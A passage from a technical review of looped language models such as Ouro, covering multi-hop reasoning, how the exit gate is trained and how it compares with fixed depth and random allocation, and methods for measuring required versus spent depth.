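The larger model's composition gain persisted under every change of wording and format that Mu and Wang tried, but the smaller model's fell to −6.0 points when they replaced the names, containers and relations, and to −8.8 when they also shuffled the facts and added distracting lines. In those prompts, the extra loops didn't help the smaller model more on two-hop questions than on one-hop questions.

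The query repair also worked less well in larger scenes. Across four other formats, late queries repaired 31 to 48 percent of errors in scenes with eight people and 20 to 25 percent in scenes with 16, though this was still well above the result with queries from another example.

On natural two-hop questions with the relevant passages in the prompt, looping raised the smaller model's accuracy from 78.3 to 93.3 percent. But its late queries repaired only 7.4 percent of the first loop's errors, compared with 6.3 percent for queries from another question. The larger model's late queries did somewhat better, repairing 33.6 percent of errors, compared with 19.4 percent for queries from another question. The difference was smaller on a second set of questions, at 31.8 percent compared with 23.6 percent.

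Swapping queries between natural questions did not make the larger model follow the other question's bridge entity. It chose the answer matching that entity in 27.7 percent of cases, compared with 26.2 percent when the queries came from an unrelated question. Extra loops clearly help on natural questions, but there is no good evidence that they do so by passing on a bridge entity. Much of the gain could come from better reading of the passages.

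Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, found a looser parallel when they asked Ouro to write calls to software functions. The smaller model's accuracy stopped improving after fewer loops on simple requests than on requests that needed several calls. The larger model came close to its best accuracy by loop 3 on every kind of request. The calls did not depend on one another, so requests for several calls required the model to coordinate more but not to chain more hops.

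### Longer chains

Results for only one and two hops can't show how the number of loops needed grows with the number of hops. If each extra hop took one more loop, the larger model would run out of loops at around four hops, but it might instead handle several hops in one loop.

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that the number of loops Ouro needs for a multi-step problem depends on how it was trained. They fine-tuned the larger Ouro model on a word puzzle in which each step removes the leftmost neighboring pair of opposites. The model had to name the pair removed at a given step, from the first to the fourth. When they trained it to produce the result of one more step after each loop, it did so. When they trained only the answer after loop 4, it got 255 of 256 requests right by loop 3, so four dependent steps don't have to take four loops.

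Wu, Hu and Zhang also gave Ouro stories in which a letter passes from person to person. After fine-tuning on one to four transfers, the model got none of 256 eight-transfer questions right. They then froze the model and trained an added layer to adjust the hidden states before loops 2 to 4, using examples with up to eight transfers. With this layer, the model got 251 right, so four loops were enough for eight hops. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads in the last loop from the adjusted run to the unadjusted one, the model got 248 right. This fits Mu and Wang's account, since changing where the model attended was enough to change how far it followed the chain.

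Judging by the accuracies on Mu and Wang's scenes, a halting rule for the larger model should stop one-hop questions after the first loop and give many two-hop questions a second. In the smaller model, it should stop many two-hop questions after loop 3. Mu and Wang did not record when Ouro's own exit gate would have stopped the loops.

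## Whether Ouro's exit gate gives more loops to the questions that need them

Ouro needs two or three loops to answer many two-hop questions, but Mu and Wang's results don't show whether its exit gate would have let it run that long. Other tests suggest that the gate is somewhat better than chance at picking which exam questions need more loops. On logic problems, it showed no clear advantage over assigning the same loops at random. Simple rules that need no training do about as well as the gate on most benchmarks. No published study appears to plot the released gate's exit loop against the number of hops.

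### A gate trained in two stages

The gate is a single linear layer. After each loop t, it takes a token's hidden state and outputs a halting value λₜ. PonderNet's formula turns these values into p₁ to p₄, the probabilities of stopping at each of the four loops.

In the first stage, Zhu and colleagues trained the gate together with the language model. The loss for each token was

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄ − β × H(p)

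where ℓₜ is the prediction loss after loop t and H(p) is the entropy of the four probabilities. The weight β was 0.1 at first and 0.05 later.

The entropy term is meant to keep the gate from always using the last loop. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate shifts probability to them. They then get more of the training signal and improve further, which shifts still more probability to them. Rewarding entropy keeps some probability on every loop. Up to a constant, the term is equivalent to PonderNet's KL penalty with a uniform prior, but PonderNet itself uses a prior that favors early stopping.

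As a result, the first stage doesn't penalize extra loops. For a given set of losses, L is lowest when each pₜ is proportional to exp(−ℓₜ/β). If a token's loss is the same after every loop, each loop gets a probability of 0.25, and the expected number of loops is 2.5 even though one would be enough. If the losses are 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.45 and β = 0.05, the probabilities are about 0.02, 0.15, 0.41 and 0.41, so the fourth loop gets as much probability as the third even though it doesn't lower the loss.

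Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, saw this happen when they trained a model of Ouro's design with eight loops. Loops five to eight changed the prediction loss by about 0.01 or less, yet the gate spread its probability evenly over loops four to eight. They also saw the gate collapse in the opposite direction. With β = 0.05 and a learning rate that started at full strength, it soon stopped almost everything after the first loop, and it continued to do so until the run ended at step 2,267. With β = 0.15, the gate recovered within about 1,000 steps. The prediction loss looked normal during the collapse. A jointly trained gate's stopping point can therefore depend on the training settings as well as on the text.

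In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. For each token, they measured how much the latest loop had lowered the loss,

Iₜ = max(0, ℓₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ)

and converted this into a target probability of continuing:

wₜ = σ(50 × (Iₜ − 0.005))

If the loop lowered the loss by 0.05, the target is about 0.90. If it lowered the loss by 0.005, the target is 0.5, and if it didn't help, the target is 0.44.

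The target at loop 2 thus depends on whether loop 2 helped, which is only a rough guide to whether loop 3 will help. If the loss on a two-hop question stays flat at loop 2, while the model works out the bridge entity, and then falls at loop 3, the target at loop 2 favors stopping one loop too early. The halting head in RecurTrace had a better target in this respect, because its labels took all later loops into account.

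The targets also never strongly favor stopping. Since Iₜ can't be negative, the target for continuing is at least 0.44, so the target for stopping is at most 0.56. Loop 1 has no target of its own. If its stopping probability is close to zero and no later loop improves the prediction, a gate that matched its targets exactly would reach a total stopping probability of 0.56 after loop 2 and 0.81 after loop 3. Popescu and colleagues fitted gates to their frozen arithmetic models with a similar objective. Those gates tended to stop later than gates fitted with PonderNet's loss, and the extra loops brought no benefit.

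### From probabilities to an exit loop

To get an exit loop from these probabilities, Ouro adds them up and stops at the first loop where the total reaches a threshold q. Suppose the gate outputs 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops:

| Loop | Gate output | Probability of stopping here | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
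| 4 | takes the rest | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The token exits at loop 2 if q is 0.5, at loop 3 if q is 0.8 and at loop 4 if q is 0.9. An average exit loop is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold q.

An early exit also saves no computation in the released code. According to Pagadala's *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, the program runs all four loops at every token position, then finds the first loop where the total reaches q and makes the prediction from that loop's state. Studies that report savings assume a version that skips the remaining loops. Popescu and colleagues estimate that skipping them would make the smaller Ouro model 1.24 to 1.58 times as fast on four benchmarks.

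### The gate against a fixed depth

The best evidence for the gate is Zhu and colleagues' test of the smaller model on MMLU's exam questions. When questions exited after an average of 2.5 loops, accuracy was about 64 percent with the first-stage gate and 66 percent with the second-stage gate. When every question exited at the same loop, accuracy was 60.4 percent at loop 2 and 66.7 percent at loop 3.

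A fixed depth is a fairly weak baseline, however, because random stopping can also average a number of loops between two depths. Stopping each question at loop 2 or loop 3 with equal probability would also average 2.5 loops, and would get about 63.6 percent right. No other random mix with the same average would do better, because each loop adds less accuracy than the one before. The first-stage gate was therefore hardly better than chance at choosing questions. The second stage added about two points that random allocation can't explain, which is modest evidence that the fully trained gate gives loops to questions where they help. But MMLU questions have no hop count, so the test can't show whether those questions have more hops.

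The gate has a larger advantage over a fixed depth on ordinary text, where each token can exit separately. Wu and colleagues measured a prediction loss of 1.2707 bits per byte for Ouro with its gate at an average of 2.44 loops, compared with 1.5710 for a fixed depth. Much of that advantage depends on processing tokens one at a time, because tokens processed together must all keep looping until the last one stops. The advantage shrank to 0.0124 bits per byte with 32 tokens in each pass. It disappeared with 2,048, when the model averaged 3.98 of its four loops.

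### The gate against simple rules

A model can beat a fixed depth without a trained gate. On MMLU, a rule that stops when the hidden state barely changes between loops came within one or two points of the fully trained gate at an average of two to three loops.

Popescu and colleagues made a broader comparison, using both released Ouro models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Without changing the models, they compared the gate with exit rules based on confidence or on how much the prediction or hidden state had changed since the previous loop. They chose every threshold on one set of questions and tested it on another.

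The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate and used fewer loops in three of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The gate used fewer loops with at least equal accuracy in another three. In the remaining six, the more accurate method used more loops; it was the gate in four and the rule in two. On HellaSwag, the smaller model got 72.8 percent right with the gate and an average of 3.94 loops, and 72.9 percent with a rule based on hidden-state movement and 3.13 loops. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy was 59.8 percent with the gate and 2.65 loops, and 59.5 percent with the best simple rule and 3.12 loops.

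This comparison slightly favors the simple rules, because Popescu and colleagues picked the best of several rules for each combination. Many of the accuracy differences are also small and come from single runs, so neither approach seems clearly better on the released models.

The averages also can't show which benchmarks would get more loops at the same threshold, because each benchmark had its own. In the smaller model, the gate averaged 2.65 loops on ARC-Challenge and 2.72 on ARC-Easy, even though ARC-Challenge is harder.

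### How the choice of threshold changes the winner

Pagadala found that the procedure for choosing thresholds can determine which method performs better. The study used the smaller Ouro model and made one stopping decision per question, based on the gate's output at the last token before the answer. It mainly compared the gate with a trained probe, a small classifier that predicts after each loop whether the model's chosen answer will stay the same through loop 4. The probe's inputs include the model's confidence and the gate's running total.

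Both methods had to save as many loops as possible while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four. The lenient version applied this limit only to the loss observed on development questions. The strict version also applied it to an upper estimate of the loss, calculated by repeatedly resampling those questions.

Pagadala then ran the chosen settings once on 8,517 questions that had played no part in the choice. The main comparison covers 4,750 of them, from OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag. The other 3,767 come from two benchmarks that were also absent from development. These are the shares of the four-loop budget that each method saved, averaged over the three main benchmarks:

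| Requirement on development questions | Exit gate | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Observed loss within one point | 35.9% | 33.7% |
| Observed loss and upper estimate within one point | 18.6% | 23.9% |

The gate did better under the lenient requirement, and the probe did better under the strict one. Both differences are much larger than sampling error, but the gate's advantage is hard to interpret. The lenient settings lost more than one point on the new questions in five of the six combinations of method and benchmark, so the comparison is mostly between settings that failed. The strict settings stayed within one point in every combination, although the probe lost more accuracy on average than the gate (0.39 points compared with 0.08).

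Training the probe brought no demonstrated benefit either. A KL rule, which stops when the probabilities of the answer options hardly change between loops, saved 23.8 percent under the strict requirement. This differs from the probe's saving by about 0.1 percentage points, which is well within sampling error.

The gate's tendency to keep looping helped on unfamiliar questions. On Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations, the probe stopped 1,785 of 1,930 questions at loop 2 and lost 3.26 points of accuracy. The gate let 1,716 of them run for all four loops and lost no accuracy. But a rule that almost always runs every loop can avoid errors without being able to distinguish one question from another.

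An exploratory analysis of the development questions measured that ability more directly. It randomly paired cases where the model had already reached the answer it would keep with cases where its answer would still change. The gate gave the settled case the higher stopping score in about 60 percent of pairs, compared with 69 percent for the probe and 50 percent for guessing. By this measure, the gate has only a little information about which questions need more loops. The test may understate that information, because Zhu and colleagues trained the gate to make a decision for every token, and Pagadala read its score at only one token.

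### The same loops, assigned at random

A more demanding test keeps the mix of loop counts the same and changes only which questions get which count. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) ran this test on synthetic logic problems. Each problem lists a few facts and if-then rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Proof depth, the number of rules the solver has to apply, ranges from two to four. It is close to a hop count for questions whose facts are all in the prompt.

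The main model was a version of the larger Ouro with additional reinforcement learning at a fixed four loops. Kirin sampled two answers for each of 50 test questions and counted a question as solved if either was correct. Using more than one loop clearly helped on these problems. The main model solved 38 percent with one loop, 84 percent with two, 86 percent with three and 80 percent with four. A version without the additional training solved 18 percent with one loop and 70 percent with four.

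Kirin then compared ways of deciding how many loops each question should get. One used Ouro's gate, averaged over all tokens in the prompt. Another used a probe that reads the hidden states of the first loop and predicts the fewest loops that will be enough. For each method, Kirin also made 100 random assignments, which distributed the same mix of loop counts among the questions at random.

The probe did not beat the 95th percentile of the random assignments on either model at any of 19 average depths. The gate beat it once, at an average of 3.52 loops, where it solved 88 percent of questions and the 95th percentile was 86.1 percent. That is a difference of about one question out of 50, and with this many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck.

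### How the gate can win on MMLU but not on logic

Kirin argues that the logic result does not contradict the MMLU result, because Zhu and colleagues compared the gate with using one depth for every token, not with assigning the gate's depths at random. They did use that baseline, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the fully trained gate also scored about two points higher on MMLU than the best random mix.

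The small size of the logic test matters more. With only 50 questions, two percentage points is one question, so the test could easily have missed an advantage as small as the one on MMLU.

It had a much better chance of detecting a gate that allocates loops almost perfectly. Suppose half the questions get one loop and half get two. A random assignment would solve about 61 percent, halfway between 38 and 84. If every question solved with one loop is also solved with two, 46 percent of questions need the second loop. Giving it only to those questions would solve 84 percent with slightly fewer loops overall. A gate close to this would have stood out from random assignment. The two results are therefore compatible if the gate allocates loops slightly better than chance but far from ideally.

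The way Kirin used the gate may also have weakened it. The gate's training objective applies to single tokens, but Kirin averaged over the whole prompt, which mixes the tokens that matter for the proof with many that don't. The additional reinforcement learning may also have changed the hidden states that the gate reads. Finally, the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so a four-step proof doesn't require four hops inside the hidden states, and the result is only weak evidence about latent multi-hop reasoning.

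### Tokens that settle after one loop

Most tokens in a long answer may need little looping. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) examined eight looped models, including four versions of Ouro. For each token in a generated answer, they recorded the loop after which the model's top prediction stopped changing. In all four Ouro versions and two of the other models, the top prediction was final after the first loop for 76 to 89 percent of tokens. Ouro's gate signaled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the prediction had settled.

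Ouro normally runs four loops, so a prediction that settles at loop 1 can be followed by at most three more. The reported delay of at least 3.2 loops was possible only because Olszowiec and colleagues ran the model for six loops, two more than in training. Since no prediction can settle before loop 1, a delay that long means the gate signaled a stop after loop 4 on average. In a normal run, many of those tokens would have reached the last loop first. The measurements therefore support the view that the gate stops late, but in a four-loop model it must waste fewer loops than the reported delay.

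They also don't show that Ouro could exit after one loop on multi-hop questions. The count covers every token in an answer, and many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. The few that depend on a chain of facts could all be among the 11 to 24 percent that settle later. When the model in Mu and Wang's experiment had to answer without writing anything first, one loop was often not enough for two-hop questions.

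### Exit depth on longer chains

In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) come closest to plotting exit depth against hops. They froze the smaller Ouro model and trained small adapters so that it would give good answers to multiple-choice questions after each of eight loops. They left its exit gate unchanged.

One task is a chain of statements about who is lying. In one example, Omar is honest, Bert vouches for Omar and Ben calls Bert a liar. To work out whether Ben is honest, the model has to follow the chain from one person to the next. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate stopped after an average of 3.6 loops on chains with one step, 6.5 on chains with eight and 7.7 on chains with sixteen. On a second task, tracking objects as they change places, the average rose from 2.8 to 4.8 to 6.2 loops.

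Ouro's gate can run more loops on longer chains, even though nobody trained it to count steps. On the liar chains, the average number of loops rose by about 0.4 per step between one and eight steps and more slowly after that, partly because it was approaching the maximum of eight. The additional loops also seem to be useful. On chains of 9 to 16 steps, longer than any in training, the adapted model got 72.6 percent right after eight loops, while a larger model without loops stayed at chance (50 percent). Over all 10,027 test questions, most of them unrelated to these chains, the gate matched the accuracy of eight loops with an average of 4.5.

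These results don't transfer directly to the released model. The adapters changed the hidden states that the gate reads, and training on the answer after every loop may have made those states better suited to early exits. Each extra step in a liar chain also adds a statement to the prompt, so the gate could be responding partly to length. The released model also has less room to add loops. The adapted model already ran for 3.6 loops on one-step liar chains, and a four-loop model that stopped equally late could add only 0.4 loops for longer chains.

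## How to measure whether loops follow hops

The liar chains don't show whether Ouro's exit gate responded to hops or to length, and most of the earlier experiments have gaps. Some counted loops without checking how many the questions needed, while others found out how many the questions needed but didn't use a halting rule.

### What each experiment measured

In this table, required depth counts as measured if researchers checked the model's answers after different numbers of loops.

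| Case | Measure of difficulty | Learned halting | Required depth | Spent depth | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer on bAbI | Supporting facts (1 to 3) | Yes | No | Yes, averaged over positions | None |
| PonderNet on image pairs | Links (1 or 2) | Yes | No | Not by number of links | None |
| Mixture-of-depths and mixture-of-recursions | None (ordinary text) | Yes, mostly with a fixed budget | No | By token, not by question | None |
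| Huginn's exit rule | Exam subject | No | Only on other benchmarks | Yes, averaged over written tokens | None |
| Fact chains of Kohli and colleagues | Hops | No, rule added after training | Yes | Yes | Hidden states swapped between queries |
| Modular arithmetic of Popescu and colleagues | Operations (up to 10) | Both kinds | Yes | Yes | New gates fitted to frozen states |
| Ouro scenes of Mu and Wang | Hops (1 or 2) | Gate not used | Yes | No | Attention queries moved between loops |
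| Ouro's exit gate | Benchmark, or steps in a proof or chain | Yes | Only as average accuracy per loop | Yes | Loop counts shuffled across questions |

Only the fact chains and the arithmetic expressions have both depths and a known difficulty. But the halting rule for the fact chains was hand-written, and the number of operations in an expression is a rough substitute for the number of hops.

Chen's graph task is not in the table, but it comes closer than any of these. It had exact hop counts, a learned halting rule and a known required depth, and ponder time rose much more slowly than that depth. But its restriction on attention makes the model unusual, and the answers were only yes or no.

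For Ouro, the missing experiment would only require recording the trained gate's outputs on the matched questions from Mu and Wang. Mu and Wang already have the model's answers after every loop, and the released models include the gate.

### Questions that differ only in hops

A sound measurement starts with questions that differ in their number of hops but are otherwise as similar as possible. This is fairly easy when the facts are in the prompt, because every prompt can contain the same number of facts, say eight, with one, two, four or eight of them on the path to the answer. The questions should also be the same length, as in Mu and Wang's control question, which names both Bob and the box. No word in the prompt should reveal the number of hops, because a halting rule could respond to that word alone.

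Query length is harder to match across hop counts when the facts are in the weights and each hop adds a relation to the query. One option is to train the model with a filler relation that returns the entity it was given, so that a two-hop query with two fillers is as long as a four-hop query. The model might still do a lookup for each filler, so it would help to test a second kind of padding, such as a meaningless token.

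The possible answers should be the same at every hop count, and each should be correct equally often. Otherwise, a difference in loop count might come from the answers rather than the number of hops.

The model must also be able to answer each hop on its own, or a failure on a two-hop question might only show that it lacks a fact. Mu and Wang repeated their comparison using only scenes in which the model answered both one-hop questions correctly after every loop. This kept 364 of 400 scenes for the smaller model and 393 for the larger. Two-hop accuracy still rose by 33.8 and 33.3 points, respectively, between loops 1 and 3, so failures on single hops explain very little of the improvement.

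That filter would be too strict for many models that store the facts in their weights. In Massoli and colleagues' experiments, single facts took from two to almost seven loops to emerge, so hardly any would pass a test after loop 1. It makes more sense to require a correct answer by the last loop and record the loop at which each single fact becomes available. If both facts take three loops on their own and the two-hop question takes four, chaining them has added one loop.

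### Finding the required depth

Forced exits then give each question's required depth. Kohli and colleagues instead measured the average loop at which the correct entity first became the top prediction. That number can be lower than the required depth, because an answer can appear, disappear and return.

Some questions will have no required depth because the model never answers them correctly, or does so and then loses the answer at a later iteration. Leaving these questions out can make long chains look easier than they are. If a model solves only the easiest tenth of its eight-hop questions, the average required depth of that tenth is a poor estimate for eight-hop questions in general. Researchers should therefore report the share of unsolved questions at each hop count alongside the average.

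Lucky guesses cause the opposite problem. With four possible answers, a model that guesses evenly among them after the first loop will get a quarter of its unsolved questions right. Asking each question in three versions, with the answers reassigned, lowers the chance of guessing all three correctly to 1 in 64.

How to interpret a forced exit also depends on training. Ouro learned to answer after each of its four loops, while a model always trained with six loops learned to answer only after the sixth. That model's hidden state might contain the answer at loop 3 in a form the output layer can't yet decode. Required depth is still the right standard for its halting rule, since an early exit would use the same output layer, but it may overstate how many loops the model needed to chain the hops.

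The answer should ideally be a single token that the model produces without writing anything first. When a model writes out its reasoning, failures caused by limited output length can be mistaken for a limit on reasoning depth. On the logic problems Kirin used, about a quarter of the sampled answers never reached a readable conclusion, usually because the model ran out of tokens on problems with deeper proofs.

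### Counting the loops a rule actually runs

The next step is to run the halting rule on the same questions and record how many loops it runs at the position that produces the answer, rather than the average that the gate's probabilities predict. That average can be too low, as it was in the first group of models that Wu and colleagues trained, or too high. For their 370-million-parameter model trained with a loss at every loop, the predicted average was 4.1 loops, but the model ran 2.8 with a 30 percent threshold. When it processed 32 sequences together, each pass took 4.4 loops. They recommend reporting all of these numbers along with the threshold and the batch size.

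If each token can stop separately, a token that stops after loop 2 has no attention keys and values for loop 3, where later tokens may need to read them. How the model handles these missing entries also matters. Wu and colleagues compared their 370-million-parameter halting model with one that had no halting head and ran the same number of loops. The halting model's prediction loss was 0.035 bits per byte higher when the missing entries were left blank, but 0.020 lower when the token's last keys and values were reused.

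On multi-hop questions, the missing entries could include those for the bridge entity. Many evaluations let every position run to the end and choose the exits afterwards, which would hide the problem.

In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, Pagadala checked whether stored full-length runs can stand in for actual early stopping by stopping the loops early on 600 questions. The exit loop and the answer matched those from the stored runs in all 1,800 comparisons. But all positions in a question stopped at the same loop, so the check did not cover cases where one position stops early and lacks keys and values that another position needs.

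### Comparing required and spent depth

The most direct way to compare the two depths recorded for each question is to calculate their correlation. This has to be done in two ways, because a halting rule can assign more loops to questions with more hops without matching the number of loops each question needs.

Across hop counts, the test is whether the average number of loops a model runs rises with the average number required. A halting rule that responds only to question length, or to a word that gives away the number of hops, can pass this test. Within a single hop count, the test is whether questions that need more loops get more, for example whether two-hop questions that need three loops get more than those that need two. A rule based only on the number of hops will fail this test. If all questions with the same number of hops need the same number of loops, only the comparison across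 hop counts is possible.

It helps to estimate the expected difference in advance. In Mu and Wang's scenes, if correct answers stayed correct and the larger Ouro model stopped each question at its required depth, one-hop questions would average about 1.0 loops and two-hop questions about 1.4. Excluding likely guesses raises the two-hop average to about 1.5. Even a perfect gate would therefore show a difference of only about half a loop, which anyone expecting one loop per hop might mistake for a failure.

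### Choosing the threshold on separate questions

Almost every halting rule has a threshold, and researchers should choose it on questions they don't use for the final test. Popescu and colleagues used three separate sets of 50,000 expressions, one to train the models, one to choose thresholds and one to test. Researchers should use the same threshold for all hop counts. If one-hop and two-hop questions had different thresholds, part of the difference in loops would come from the researchers' choice of thresholds.

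Pagadala's results show how easily a threshold can overfit the questions used to choose it. Under the lenient requirement, which allowed a loss of up to one point of accuracy, the best setting for Ouro's gate on OpenBookQA stopped once the total stopping probability reached 0.000019, so the gate barely filtered anything. This setting lost 0.98 points on the development questions and 1.57 points on new ones.

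The final test also needs many questions. Before opening the test data, Pagadala estimated the result for 1,000 questions and a stopping rule that lost no accuracy. If stopping early switched 5 to 10 percent of answers between right and wrong, equally in both directions, the upper estimate of the accuracy loss would still be about 1.2 to 1.7 points. A few hundred questions can reveal a large failure, but they can't show that early stopping lowers accuracy by less than a point.

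### A worked example with 200 questions

Suppose a test has 100 one-hop questions that a model answers correctly from loop 1 onward and 100 two-hop questions that it answers correctly from loop 3 onward. The budget is an average of two loops per question.

| Allocation | One-hop correct | Two-hop correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop for each one-hop question, three for each two-hop question | 100 | 100 | 100% |
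| One loop for 100 random questions, three for the rest | 100 | 50 | 75% |
| Two loops for every question | 100 | 0 | 50% |

The random allocation uses no information about the questions, yet it beats the constant two loops by 25 points because it gives half of the two-hop questions three loops by chance, while the constant depth gives three loops to none of them. A halting rule that scored 75 percent here would score well above the constant depth without having learned anything about which questions need more loops.

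The constant depth does so badly in this example because the second loop is useless. On MMLU, each loop added less accuracy to Ouro than the one before, and random assignment had no such advantage over a constant depth. Since the shape of the accuracy curve isn't known in advance, a test needs to compare adaptive halting with both a constant depth and random assignment. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that adaptive stopping beat a fixed depth at every average depth on grade-school math problems, for both Ouro and Huginn. This result is useful for saving computation, but without a random assignment of the same loop counts, we can't tell how much of the advantage came from choosing the right tokens.

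Suppose a gate gives three loops to 80 of the two-hop questions and 20 of the one-hop questions, and one loop to all the others. The model averages two loops per question and answers 180 of the 200 questions correctly, or 90 percent. That is 60 percent of the way from random to perfect allocation, and the correlation between required and actual depth is also 0.6.

Random assignments vary, so the test should repeat them many times and compare the gate's score with the full range of random scores. With 200 questions, fewer than one random assignment in 20 would score above 78 percent, so a gate at 90 percent would stand out. With 50 questions, that threshold rises to 80 percent. A gate that would score 79 percent on a very large test is better than chance, but would usually be indistinguishable from chance with 50 questions. Kirin's random-assignment test, which found no clear advantage for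 Ouro's gate, had 50 questions.

The comparison within a hop count matters too, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose half of the two-hop questions need two loops and the other half need four. A rule based only on the number of hops might give all of them three loops and score 75 percent overall. A rule that gives each question the number of loops it needs would score 100 percent with the same average for each hop count, so the two rules would look identical on a graph of average loops against hops.

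Researchers can separate these two abilities by shuffling loop counts twice, first among all questions and then only among questions with the same number of hops. In the changed example, shuffling the loop counts of two and four among the two-hop questions gives 87.5 percent on average. A halting rule that beats the second shuffle must use something about the individual question other than its hop count.

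Shuffling also compares a model with itself, so differences in training can't produce the result. Such differences can distort a comparison with a separate baseline. Wu and colleagues compared their halting model with one that had no halting head and had rarely been trained to answer after only about three loops. When they retrained that baseline with shallower depths, the halting model's lead shrank to about a third of its former size, and most of the remaining lead came from giving the right tokens more loops.

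### Other reasons for extra loops

A halting rule that passes all these tests may still be responding to something correlated with hops, most obviously length. Adding irrelevant facts to one-hop questions tests for this directly. If the model then runs for as many iterations as it does on two-hop questions, the rule is probably responding to length or to the search for the right fact.

Rare words can also delay an exit. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top predictions in the early layers of language models are mostly common words, which seem to serve as statistical guesses before the model has taken in the context. A common answer might therefore rank first after one loop, while a rare name needs more loops for the same number of hops. Using the same answers equally often at every hop count keeps word frequency from skewing the comparison.

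Low confidence can keep a model looping even on a one-hop question. If the question is about an obscure singer, for example, the probability may be spread over several names, so a confidence-based halting rule lets the loops continue as it would for a question with many hops. A good test should include one-hop questions that the model answers correctly but with low confidence. If these get as many loops as two-hop questions, the rule is responding to confidence rather than the number of hops.

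Halting rules based on confidence can also exaggerate a real difference in how many loops questions need. In the models of Kohli and colleagues, the margin of the correct answer peaked at a lower value on longer chains. A rule that requires a fixed margin may therefore stop long after the answer is correct, and the delay may grow with the chain. Subtracting the required depth from the depth used reveals this delay. For example, a rule that runs one loop too many on one-hop questions and three too many on four-hop questions overstates how much more depth the longer chains need.

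Shortcuts that skip the bridge entity make the required depth look too low. Changing one fact can expose them. If Bob's box changes from D to A and everything else stays the same, the answer should change to the color in box A. If an early answer stays the same, it didn't depend on which box Bob has.

A model that handles several hops in one loop may use the same number of loops on all short chains. Its required depth will then also be the same across those chains, which is the main reason to measure required depth.

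Finally, averaging over tokens can hide extra loops that only a few tokens need. If one token in a 20-token answer needs two extra loops, the average rises by only 0.1. Including prompt tokens can also shift the average. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of eight looped models, predictions settled later in the prompt than in the answer. Huginn was one of the two exceptions, and its predictions also settled much more gradually than Ouro's. Only a third of Huginn's answer tokens were final after the first loop, and it took 8 to 11 of 16 loops for 90 percent to settle. An average over all tokens therefore depends on the model and the length of the prompt as well as on the question.

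### Depth scores in ordinary transformers

Ordinary transformers are a useful comparison because they have no halting rule, so their depth doesn't vary with the question. Researchers can still test whether longer chains of hops use later layers, and two groups that did so reached different conclusions.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that they do. Working mainly with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, they skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured how much this changed the computation in the later part. If eₗ is the importance of layer l by this measure, the depth score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

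d = Σ l × eₗ / Σ eₗ

If layers 10, 20 and 30 had importances of 2, 1 and 1 and no other layer mattered, the score would be (20 + 20 + 30) / 4 = 17.5. A model that relied more on later layers for harder questions would get a higher score on those questions.

The score did not rise with the number of hops in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions, or with the difficulty level in MATH. Csordás and colleagues also traced single examples by erasing the state of one token at one layer. In arithmetic, all the input tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and later steps of a calculation used no more layers than earlier ones. The result for the two-hop example was less clear. The layers in the second half of the network mainly refined the prediction for the current token and had little effect on later ones.

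*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* supports this picture with different evidence. It finds that a language model's prediction loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors rather than build on one another's results.

But the negative result is weaker than it seems. Csordás and colleagues used only 20 examples for each number of hops or difficulty level, and a score averaged over a whole network can miss a local change. If a second hop moved 5 percent of the importance from layer 20 to layer 40, the score would rise by only one layer. They also found that small models trained from scratch on math problems used more depth for later steps. The effect was larger in a model that reuses its layers, although they looked at only four examples. Large models' fixed use of depth may therefore result from how they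 are trained rather than being unavoidable in transformers.

### Family stories with two to ten hops

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with a more controlled task. Their stories give one family relation per sentence. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to continue with "daughter". All 14 possible answers are single tokens, so the computation of interest ends at one position. The team tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length from two to ten hops.

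They used the logit lens to see when an answer becomes available. This method applies the model's output layer to the hidden state after each layer. It is the closest equivalent to a forced exit in an ordinary transformer, but most of these models never learned to answer from their middle layers. Family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the network, earlier in some model families than in others, so layer numbers can't be compared across model families.

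In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In several of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This is what we would expect if longer chains needed more layers. But the total probability of all family words also rose at later layers in long stories. Every story ends with the same kind of sentence, so predicting that a family word comes next shouldn't require any hops, and at least part of the delay may have nothing to do with chaining.

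Curth and colleagues used causal patching to follow the information itself. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and kept only cases in which this changed the model's answer. Then they ran the changed story again and restored the hidden state from the original story at one layer and one position. The recovery score measures how much of the original answer comes back. Let D be the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. Then

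recovery = (D after patching − D in the changed story) / (D in the original story − D in the changed story)

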